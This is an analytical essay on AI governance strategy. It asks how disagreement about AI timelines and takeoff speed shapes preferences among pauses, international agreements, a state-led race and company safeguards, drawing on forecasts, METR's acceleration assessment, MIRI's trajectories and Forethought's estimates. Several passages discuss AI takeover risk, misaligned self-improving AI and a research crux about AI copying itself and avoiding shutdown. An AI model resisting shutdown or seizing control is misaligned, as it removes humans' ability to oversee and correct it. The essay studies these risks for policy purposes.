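A rival can respond to a race by racing harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises a model of two competitors by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its inputs are the gap between the two sides, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on those inputs, the model has four outcomes:

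- Both sides prefer to pause, and do.
- Both race.
- Both prefer to pause, but each is afraid that the other will continue.
- The leader pauses, and the follower sprints to overtake it.

Supporters of a state-led race mostly fear the last outcome and want to prevent it by restricting the follower's chips. In the model, however, that outcome ends when the follower becomes more worried about a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. A bigger prize for the winner also narrows the range of agreements that both sides would find rational. President Trump may therefore make China less willing to stop when he says that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay suggest the same. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve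 American dominance.

Defenders of a race can answer that China would go ahead whatever the United States did. If so, American restraint would only change who develops advanced AI first. The dispute is over how much each country's speed depends on the other's, and the evidence so far is mixed, since China has also agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States. Katzke and Futerman see a further danger in the assumptions behind a race. If the winner could dominate everyone else, a country that was about to lose would have a strong reason to sabotage or even attack the leader's project.

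Winning the race would also concentrate power. A government that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could probably force other demands on them, and might use the same systems against opponents at home. Supporters may still prefer a temporary monopoly under a democratic government to many reckless developers. But the winning government would decide when the monopoly ended, and its voters and courts might have little power left to force it to give the monopoly up.

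A race tends to shorten the lead it was meant to create. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to set an example on safety also pushes others to race. The same applies to countries. If competition doubled everyone's speed, a 12-month lead would shrink to six months, though the follower would have just as much work left to do. Institutions that take years to act would have half as much time.

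Spending the lead on safety also requires a leader who is willing to slow down. The belief that losing would be a disaster makes a government eager to race and makes every month of delay look dangerous. Trump has rejected a slowdown and called fear of AI a "hoax". Under a president with that view, a national project could gain a lead of a year or more without carrying out Plan B, because the government would use the time to get further ahead.

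## How far disagreement about time explains disagreement about paths

The worked example showed that two people who disagree only about time can rank the paths in opposite orders. Real advocates also disagree about how hard alignment is and what governments will do. If disagreement about time explained most of their disputes, people with similar forecasts would mostly favour similar paths, and people who changed their forecasts would often change which path they favour. Advocates' writing from 2025 and 2026 allows a rough check of both predictions.

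### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts earlier. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates, based on a survey of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, falls in between.

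| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones (Superhuman AI Researcher) | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
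| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", which also has to pass a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

These dates rest on different assumptions. AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development very much. The 2047 and 2050 medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Someone who accepted both the 80% and the 2050 median would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall median would be later.

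The milestones differ too, since AI could take over AI research before it outperforms lawyers and accountants. But AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that the broader milestone will also arrive before 2028, so about two decades of disagreement remain. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They add that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

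The forecasts have also moved quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with *AI 2027*, their group's scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which by itself would put that takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their dates only slightly earlier. By November, the group thought AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. (thezvi puts the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 below 50%.)

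Past accuracy gives little reason to favor either superforecasters or subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from 2022 about AI and other global risks and found the two groups about equally accurate.

### Whether AI research is already accelerating

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its estimate that progress has roughly doubled is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

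The estimate depends heavily on the method (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026; Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall estimate | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
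| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

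A different benchmark would make the result much less surprising. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone contributes a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That is the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said it did so partly to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions and has promised a separate analysis from Anthropic. METR warns that its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may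 have been unusually slow.

Earlier findings pointed the other way. Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops from AI to AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, and Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace. These findings may be compatible with METR's result, which covers newer models and has a wide margin of error. A single doubling also cannot show whether the next one will come sooner. Research speed doubles even in the slow case from the first section, so an observer who had seen only the first doubling could not tell that case from the fast one.

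METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Employees mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

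Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. Inside those companies, AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends imply. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable figures, so he and the fast forecasters partly describe different companies and different kinds of work.

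AI Futures Project checked its new dates with several methods. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Extending the trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But nearly all of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

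The group's forecasts also imply a fast start to takeoff. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027 and AI better than experts at virtually everything has about even odds of arriving before 2028, there is a good chance that less than a year separates them.

### Five positions compared

The table adds the long-timeline position of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform society over decades, like electricity, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. Greenblatt represents researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

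| Position | Timeline | Takeoff | Difficulty of alignment | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Years to decades | Less than ten years from human level to superhuman, possibly much less | Hard, with human extinction the likely result of failure | Build the means to halt AI worldwide, then probably use them |
| AI Futures Project | AI can do all AI research in 2027 | Good chance of a first stage lasting months | Companies are not on track to solve it in time | A pause across the industry, then an international agreement |
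| Greenblatt | No date in his plans; expected only a modest speed-up of research in 2026 | A few months or less for safety work in the cases he prioritizes | 7% risk of AI takeover with ten careful years, 75% with almost no effort | Most effort on work inside companies |
| Anthropic | Agents capable of enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, as of September 2026 | Could accelerate further by default | Repeated testing may be enough for early human-level systems | Company measures, then federal rules on testing and pace |
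| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Slow, because adoption is slow | Catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Ordinary regulation and a society that can absorb shocks |

Narayanan and Kapoor, in the last row, fit the usual pattern, since they expect the most time and want the least drastic measures. But they also doubt that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, and someone with that view could reject a halt on any timeline, so we can't tell from their row how much of their ranking comes from timing.

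The other four consider it possible that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years, but they recommend different paths. MIRI's recommendations are closest to AI Futures Project's, although MIRI allows for anything from years to decades and AI Futures Project names a single year. Anthropic's warnings about the coming year are nearly as urgent as AI Futures Project's, but Amodei opposes a general pause. How hard each of the four expects alignment to be seems to predict its preferred path better than its timeline does.

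### MIRI's four trajectories

MIRI gives the most detailed example of a ranking of paths that barely depends on when advanced AI arrives. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates four dangers under each. One of these dangers is "lock-in", in which society gets stuck with harmful rulers or values, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

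| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and probably use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The United States races to superintelligence and to control over AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Governments leave most decisions to the companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
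| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The US National Project is the state-led race described earlier. MIRI's *Summary* argues that winning it would not help, because the AI systems would eventually hold the power. Light-Touch resembles the situation in April 2026. Under it, MIRI expects companies to release powerful models openly, and it thinks biological weapons are much easier to make with AI than to defend against.

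Threat of Sabotage, which is not among the six paths listed in the first section, works only while countries can see and disrupt one another's projects. Seeing and disrupting them is easier when training needs thousands of chips in one place. Agreements could give countries more access to each other's projects. But a failed threat could start a war, and countries might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

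These ratings apply to each trajectory once it is under way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a halt as difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", because it gains time without solving alignment. To decide where to put its effort, MIRI also considers how likely each trajectory is and how far extra work could reduce its danger. It concludes that work on the other three would not reduce the risk much, but it gives no numbers, so readers cannot compare that judgement with Greenblatt's.

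*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists a dozen assumptions that critics might reject. Only one covers timelines and takeoff, and its range of years to decades is so wide that few new forecasts would contradict it. Readers are more likely to disagree with MIRI about other assumptions, such as how hard alignment is or whether governments could agree to a long halt.

Time affects the order of the steps. The means to stop AI could take years to build, so MIRI wants countries to start building them before they agree that a halt is necessary. A short pause could then give countries time to arrange a lasting one. If the United States were confident that other countries' AI was not yet dangerous, it might pause alone at first and use that as leverage.

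### The same shortage of time, opposite advice

Some advocates start from the same premise, that time is short, and reach opposite conclusions. Michael Dickens, a donor who has reviewed many AI policy groups, supports campaigns for a pause. Dickens's reasons, given in a comment on the funding site Manifund, are that alignment research already gets more attention than advocacy and is unlikely to solve the problem in time. The strategist whose 2022 advice appeared earlier thought national policy was unlikely to help if AGI arrived before 2030, and recommended working with the companies instead.

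A short timeline gives both alignment research and legislation less time to succeed. It is a reason to prefer advocacy only if the lost time hurts research more than legislation, and a reason to prefer company work only if it hurts legislation more. A forecast of when AGI will arrive isn't enough to determine which is hurt more.

Views on alignment difficulty separate the two sides more clearly than timelines do. Dickens calls pause advocacy the "least-bad plan", though he does not expect it to work (*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, 2025). He puts the risk of catastrophe at around 50% and thinks that if humanity survives, it will be through luck. He also estimates that developers and investors put about 100 times as much money into making AI more capable as into aligning it (*Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, 2026). If this imbalance is the main problem, a few extra years of the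 same spending pattern might not change how he ranks the plans.

A rough model from 2024 compares donations to policy work with donations to alignment research. It treats a donation like a vote, which matters only if it tips the result. Its median guesses are that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that people will spend $1 billion, but both figures are so uncertain that a donation still has some chance of making the difference. With these invented inputs, a donation to policy work does about three times as much good as one to alignment research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raise the ratio above 1,000, but research comes out ahead if there is close to a 50% chance of solving alignment without government action. People who agree on timelines can therefore rank the two options differently because they disagree about alignment.

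Dickens and Amodei also disagree about political feasibility. Dickens thinks governments are somewhat easier to persuade than most people assume, but his case for a pause relies more on the weakness of the alternatives. He prefers a pause to softer regulation because he thinks nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction. Amodei thinks companies and regulators can manage the pace without a general halt.

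If timelines are short, the argument is about particular leaders. If AI takes over AI research by 2028, Trump and Xi will probably have to make the agreement. One writer who accepted the dates Kokotajlo gave earlier in 2026 pointed out that both men are old enough to gain personally from rapid medical progress, so a long pause might delay treatments that would have saved their lives. The writer concluded that any plan has to give these leaders a reason to carry it out. Someone else could accept the same dates and think public fear would give them that reason.

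Advocates also rank paths by different criteria. MIRI's table compares how safe each trajectory would be, while Dickens and Greenblatt ask where more effort would help most. This makes some disagreements look larger than they are, because Greenblatt, like MIRI, expects the lowest risk under strong international cooperation. But Dickens and Greenblatt use the same criterion and still recommend different work. They seem to differ mainly over how much a campaign can influence governments and how much a small team inside a company can achieve.

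The worked example can show how strong these other beliefs are. The table keeps the probability of the short scenario at 0.85 and changes only the other entries. (All the figures are still invented.)

| Beliefs | International agreement | Iterative alignment | Company action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Alignment and company action each a tenth as likely to work | 11% | 2% | 2% |
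| Governments have a 25% chance of agreeing in time in the short scenario, instead of 5% | 24% | 19% | 20% |

Either change moves the agreement from last place to first. In the second row, it ranks first with only an 11% chance of success, which is similar to Dickens's view that a pause is the best of several plans that will probably fail. Company action falls along with iterative alignment because both rely on the same safety work, whereas an agreement can hold off catastrophe without that work for as long as countries keep to it.

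With the pessimistic figures for alignment, the agreement ranks first however likely the short scenario is. New evidence about timelines would change how hopeful someone who accepts those figures is, but not how she ranks the paths. With the original figures, the ranking depends heavily on timelines. Timing therefore explains the most about how people rank the paths when they think alignment is difficult but achievable, and much less when they are almost certain it will fail.

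### What happened when forecasts changed

METR's assessment also lets readers compare the same people before and after their forecasts changed. In July 2026, AI Futures Project recommended Plan A, its proposal for an international agreement. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, everyone who contributed to the group's update thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

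Lifland and colleagues still want an international agreement, but now say that an industry-wide pause should ideally come first. They expect companies to build an AI researcher before they can align it, and think a misaligned one that improved itself would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also fear that China could steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself.

This fits the usual pattern only in part. With less time, the group put the fastest actors first, as expected, but it did not give up on the slower path even after losing one or more years. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano responded similarly to the METR assessment. He expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

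A few weeks may be too short for people to abandon plans they have publicly defended, and those who responded fastest were mostly worried already. The comparison would be more informative if it included people who initially rated the paths almost equally, since a small change in their timelines should affect them most.

Changes in forecasts may matter even less outside groups that specialize in AI risk. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. The head of an AI company and a research funder could also agree on the dates but differ in what they can do and how quickly.

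### An eight-week search for the source of disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposite views on AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

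Eleven participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The other 11 were worried subject experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

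Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this narrowing came from events outside the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

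Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. For each crux, they estimated how likely each answer was and what risk of catastrophe they would assign after learning it. The researchers could then calculate how far apart two people's risk estimates would be, on average, once they knew the answer.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A crux could still matter a lot to one person, since for at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. A question is about that informative if it has a 20% chance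 of lowering a worried participant's estimate from 25% to about 6%, and otherwise raises it to about 30%.

Near-term progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux, though it is a common subject of debates about timelines. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that changed one group's mind would therefore often not change the other's.

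The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group's median was 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures puts the risk once such AI exists at about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 therefore explains almost none of the gap. The question did not cover when before 2100 such AI would arrive, so the groups may still have expected different dates.

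Disagreement about time mattered much more for forecasts of what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The groups disagreed far less about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about whether it would do so this century.

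That 405-year difference suggests that the groups disagreed more about what happens after AI reaches human level than about how long it will take to get there. It doesn't measure takeoff speed alone, because it also reflects how much power people would hand over to AI and how hard it would be for AI to seize the rest. The groups also disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

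The 5% figure is not an estimate of how much timing explains disagreement about paths, because the researchers chose participants who already disagreed strongly and asked them about risk rather than about which path to support. The debate also predates most of the evidence from 2026. The study does show that smart, motivated people can understand each other's arguments, work together for weeks and still barely converge, so an agreed forecast is unlikely to end the dispute over paths.

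### Whether a preferred path shapes the timeline

People's preferred path could also influence their beliefs about timelines. A person who wants a pause might find evidence for short timelines unusually convincing, because it makes a pause look urgent. Someone who dislikes regulation might prefer forecasts that leave plenty of time.

Some of this influence is reasonable. A person who expects governments to stop AI development should also expect AGI to arrive later. AI Futures Project removes this effect from its forecasts by assuming no deliberate slowdown. Without that assumption, a forecaster's date for AGI depends partly on which paths they expect the world to take.

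There is little direct evidence of bias. The person who built the 2024 donation model admitted to choosing policy work before building the model. If the results had contradicted that choice, the builder would have changed the model, and would have given up the original view only if no reasonable version supported it. This is a clear case of a preference shaping an analysis, but the model estimated the value of donations, not when advanced AI will arrive.

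Social influence may have affected people's views in the adversarial collaboration. One highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information, though they may also want to agree with their friends. The researchers mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason the groups converged so little, but did not test it.

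Reactions to METR's assessment could reflect the same reliance on trusted sources. thezvi asks why so many people needed to hear from METR before believing what OpenAI and Anthropic had already said about their pace. People may reasonably have doubted the companies because they have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

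Other evidence suggests that forecasters' preferences don't control their forecasts. In February, AI Futures Project reported that progress was slower than in its own scenario, which weakened the case for urgent action. In April, it moved its forecast dates earlier and reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. thezvi reports that METR's researchers had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

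Researchers could run a better test by telling randomly chosen forecasters that a treaty had become easier to reach, telling others that it had become harder, and asking both groups when AGI would arrive if nobody slowed it down. If preferences have no effect on forecasts, the two groups should give the same dates.

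## Choosing what to work on when the order is uncertain

People have to choose what to work on before they know how much time remains. The most likely timeline may not be the best one to plan for, because the same effort could achieve much more on another. Leverage is how much good an effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. If a project does good on only one timeline, its expected value is the probability of that timeline multiplied by the project's leverage there.

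Suppose someone gives a long timeline a 70% chance and a short one 30%. She could work on a treaty that would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point on the long timeline, or on company safeguards that would lower it by two points on the short one. The treaty work would lower the risk by an expected 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points, and the safeguards by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. She should choose the safeguards, even though she thinks the short timeline is less likely.

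Forecasters have put far more work into estimating the probabilities of short and long timelines than into estimating how much leverage people would have in each. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked other researchers for help because he and his colleagues were very unsure how the considerations balanced, and researchers still disagree about this.

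### Early work and fast takeoff

In an early essay on takeoff speed, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend that safety researchers concentrate on the case where takeoff is fast, because extra research today makes the most difference there. They expect people to do much more safety work if takeoff is slow, which for them means years or decades. Researchers would then have time to learn what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society until it matched or exceeded concern about climate change, perhaps producing hundreds of times as much work as people had done before. Little of this extra work would happen in a takeoff lasting months or less.

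A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that every doubling of total research removes the same amount of risk, and that researchers have done 100 units of work when takeoff starts. If takeoff is fast, one more unit adds 1% to the total. If takeoff is slow and later researchers add 10,000 units, the extra unit adds about 0.01%. Even for someone who gives a fast takeoff only a 10% chance, the fast case contributes about 11 times as much to the extra unit's expected value as the slow case.

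The calculation exaggerates the difference because it treats early and late work as interchangeable. Early researchers can improve all the later work by starting a field or discovering where the standard methods will fail.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit their advice to technical research. People who choose a broader strategy can affect how fast takeoff is, so it would be a mistake for them to assume a fast one. The essay's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Its workings would be hard to understand, so it would be especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But that difficulty might also make it worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would oppose this kind of AI without considering that it might prevent one.

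Many people now make a similar argument about timelines, saying that fewer others will be able to contribute if time is short. Both arguments depend on how much good work others will do before the decisive moment. Today's effort therefore counts most if a short timeline leads into a fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff comes only after a long wait, others will have had years to work on the problem.

### Forethought's three scenarios

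In a January 2026 note from the research group Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill challenged the usual preference for short timelines. They accept that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But they think people also have to ask how good the future would be without a takeover, and that this depends on when AI arrives. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research, the end of the timeline as defined earlier.

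| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Takeoff | Fast, driven mainly by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Society | Much like today's, with no binding international agreements | Has had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above | Has probably depended on AI for years |
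| Safety community | Rich, but without time to spend most of its money well | Has had time to grow | Has had 20 more years to learn, but may lack good ways to spend money |

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish between preventing AI takeover and improving the future that follows if there is none. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter version of the note, gives the formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future without one, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If some action changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, the gain is:

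(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the benefit of preventing takeover, and the second is the benefit of improving what comes after. If an action raises P from 60% to 62% and K from 0.20 to 0.21, the first term is 0.004 and the second is 0.0062, so the small improvement in the future is worth more than the two-point fall in takeover risk.

Taylor and MacAskill estimated K₀ for each date by multiplying four probabilities. Each is conditional on avoiding takeover and on success in the rows above it.

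| Chance of success (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
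| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for the first row show why the middle date does best. She thinks one country may gain a decisive advantage over all others. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of this and China 10%. If the United States wins, she puts the chance of a coup at 22%, because a very fast takeoff gives institutions little time to prevent one. If China wins, she puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at 50%. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. By 2035, the risk of an American coup falls to 10%, and the total is about 21%. By 2045, China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50%, which pushes the total back up.

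The future is therefore worth about 30% more on the medium timeline than on the short one by Taylor's estimate, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. (The note also says it is worth 55% to 90% more on the medium timeline than on the long one. But Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 she reports, so the top of that range should be about 75%.)

### The break-even between 2027 and 2035

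These estimates let us compare reductions in takeover risk between the two dates. By Taylor's figures, lowering the risk by one percentage point on the medium timeline is worth 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. The future is worth only 0.21 on the short timeline, so the same benefit requires a reduction of 0.0027 ÷ 0.21, or about 1.3 points. MacAskill's figures give 1.5 points. By both estimates, a researcher who could lower the risk by two points if AI research is automated in 2027, but by only one point if that happens in 2035, has more leverage on the short timeline.

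This comparison leaves out how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 can halve the break-even, so that about 0.65 to 0.75 points on the short timeline match one point on the medium one. Many forecasters have moved their dates earlier since January, which favours planning for 2027 even if Forethought's estimates of value are right.

The advice depends on what people have to offer:

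- Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should probably focus on short timelines if they want to prevent takeover. Skilled people will be scarcer than money if time is short.
- Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. New projects could not put tens of billions of dollars to good use within a year or two. In a slower takeoff, funders might also be able to hire large numbers of AI researchers that people can still control.
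- People who want to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided should tentatively focus on long timelines such as 2045, because their work matters only if there is no takeover, and that is more likely when society has had time to prepare.

Another reason for funders to consider later dates is that they may have more resources by then. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10% to 25% a year. At that pace, its resources would grow two to six times as large in eight years. But governments and other donors would also have more time to get involved, so each dollar might matter less.

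Taylor and MacAskill call this a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They began by expecting the future to be worth most on long timelines, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. One reader objected that they barely explain why the United States would lose its lead over time. They give some reasons, including the chance that China learns to make advanced chips and its strength in expanding industrial production, but the size of the effect is a guess. The general point that a path's value depends on what kind of future it leads to is much more certain than the 30% to 50% figure. That point also counts against a state-led race, which might prevent an AI takeover but leave a few people in control of everything.

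### Which work pays off when

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* sorts policy work by how long it takes to have an effect. A reader asked Delaney for a table rating specific actions on each timeline, to show which ones do well on all of them. The table below partly does this, using his examples and some of Forethought's.

| Work | Timelines on which it is most useful | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
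| Policy and governance inside AI companies | Very short | Delaney |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Short | Forethought |
| US government policy | Nearly all | Delaney |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | Medium and long | Delaney |
| Building a career or expanding the safety community | Medium to long | Delaney |
| Supporting candidates for state or junior national office | Medium and long | Forethought |

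The entry for US government policy conflicts with the 2022 advice described earlier, whose author doubted that national policy would have a strong positive effect before 2030. Both could be right if the policy work people do depends on how much time they have. People with two years can try to tighten chip controls under existing law, while people with fifteen can work on new regulators and treaties.

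Delaney finds the case for acting on short timelines somewhat stronger overall, and suggests planning for the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. He points out that AGI is easier to prepare for if it resembles today's systems, and that people who prepare for an early date can change their plans if it passes, while those who prepare for a late date can't go back and prepare if AGI arrives sooner. The arguments for acting on longer timelines are that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that the Trump administration may be unusually hard to persuade.

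His reasons also show how views about alignment can change which date to plan for. Suppose an optimist gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 2.5% risk if it doesn't. Her total risk is 6% + 2% = 8%, and three-quarters of it comes from early arrival, so she has reason to focus on that case. A pessimist who accepts the same dates but puts the risk at 99% if AGI is early and 80% if it isn't sees almost no chance of surviving early arrival. He may prefer to work on the long timeline, where extra effort is more likely to change the outcome. These figures alone can't tell either of them where to work, because they give the size of each risk but not how much their work would change it.

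### A portfolio across timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. He considers AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His median date for its arrival is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to 100. In a later interview with Wiblin, he stressed that this uncertainty doesn't allow people to choose whichever date suits them. Governments should prepare for an early arrival while also building treaties and institutions that may take many years.

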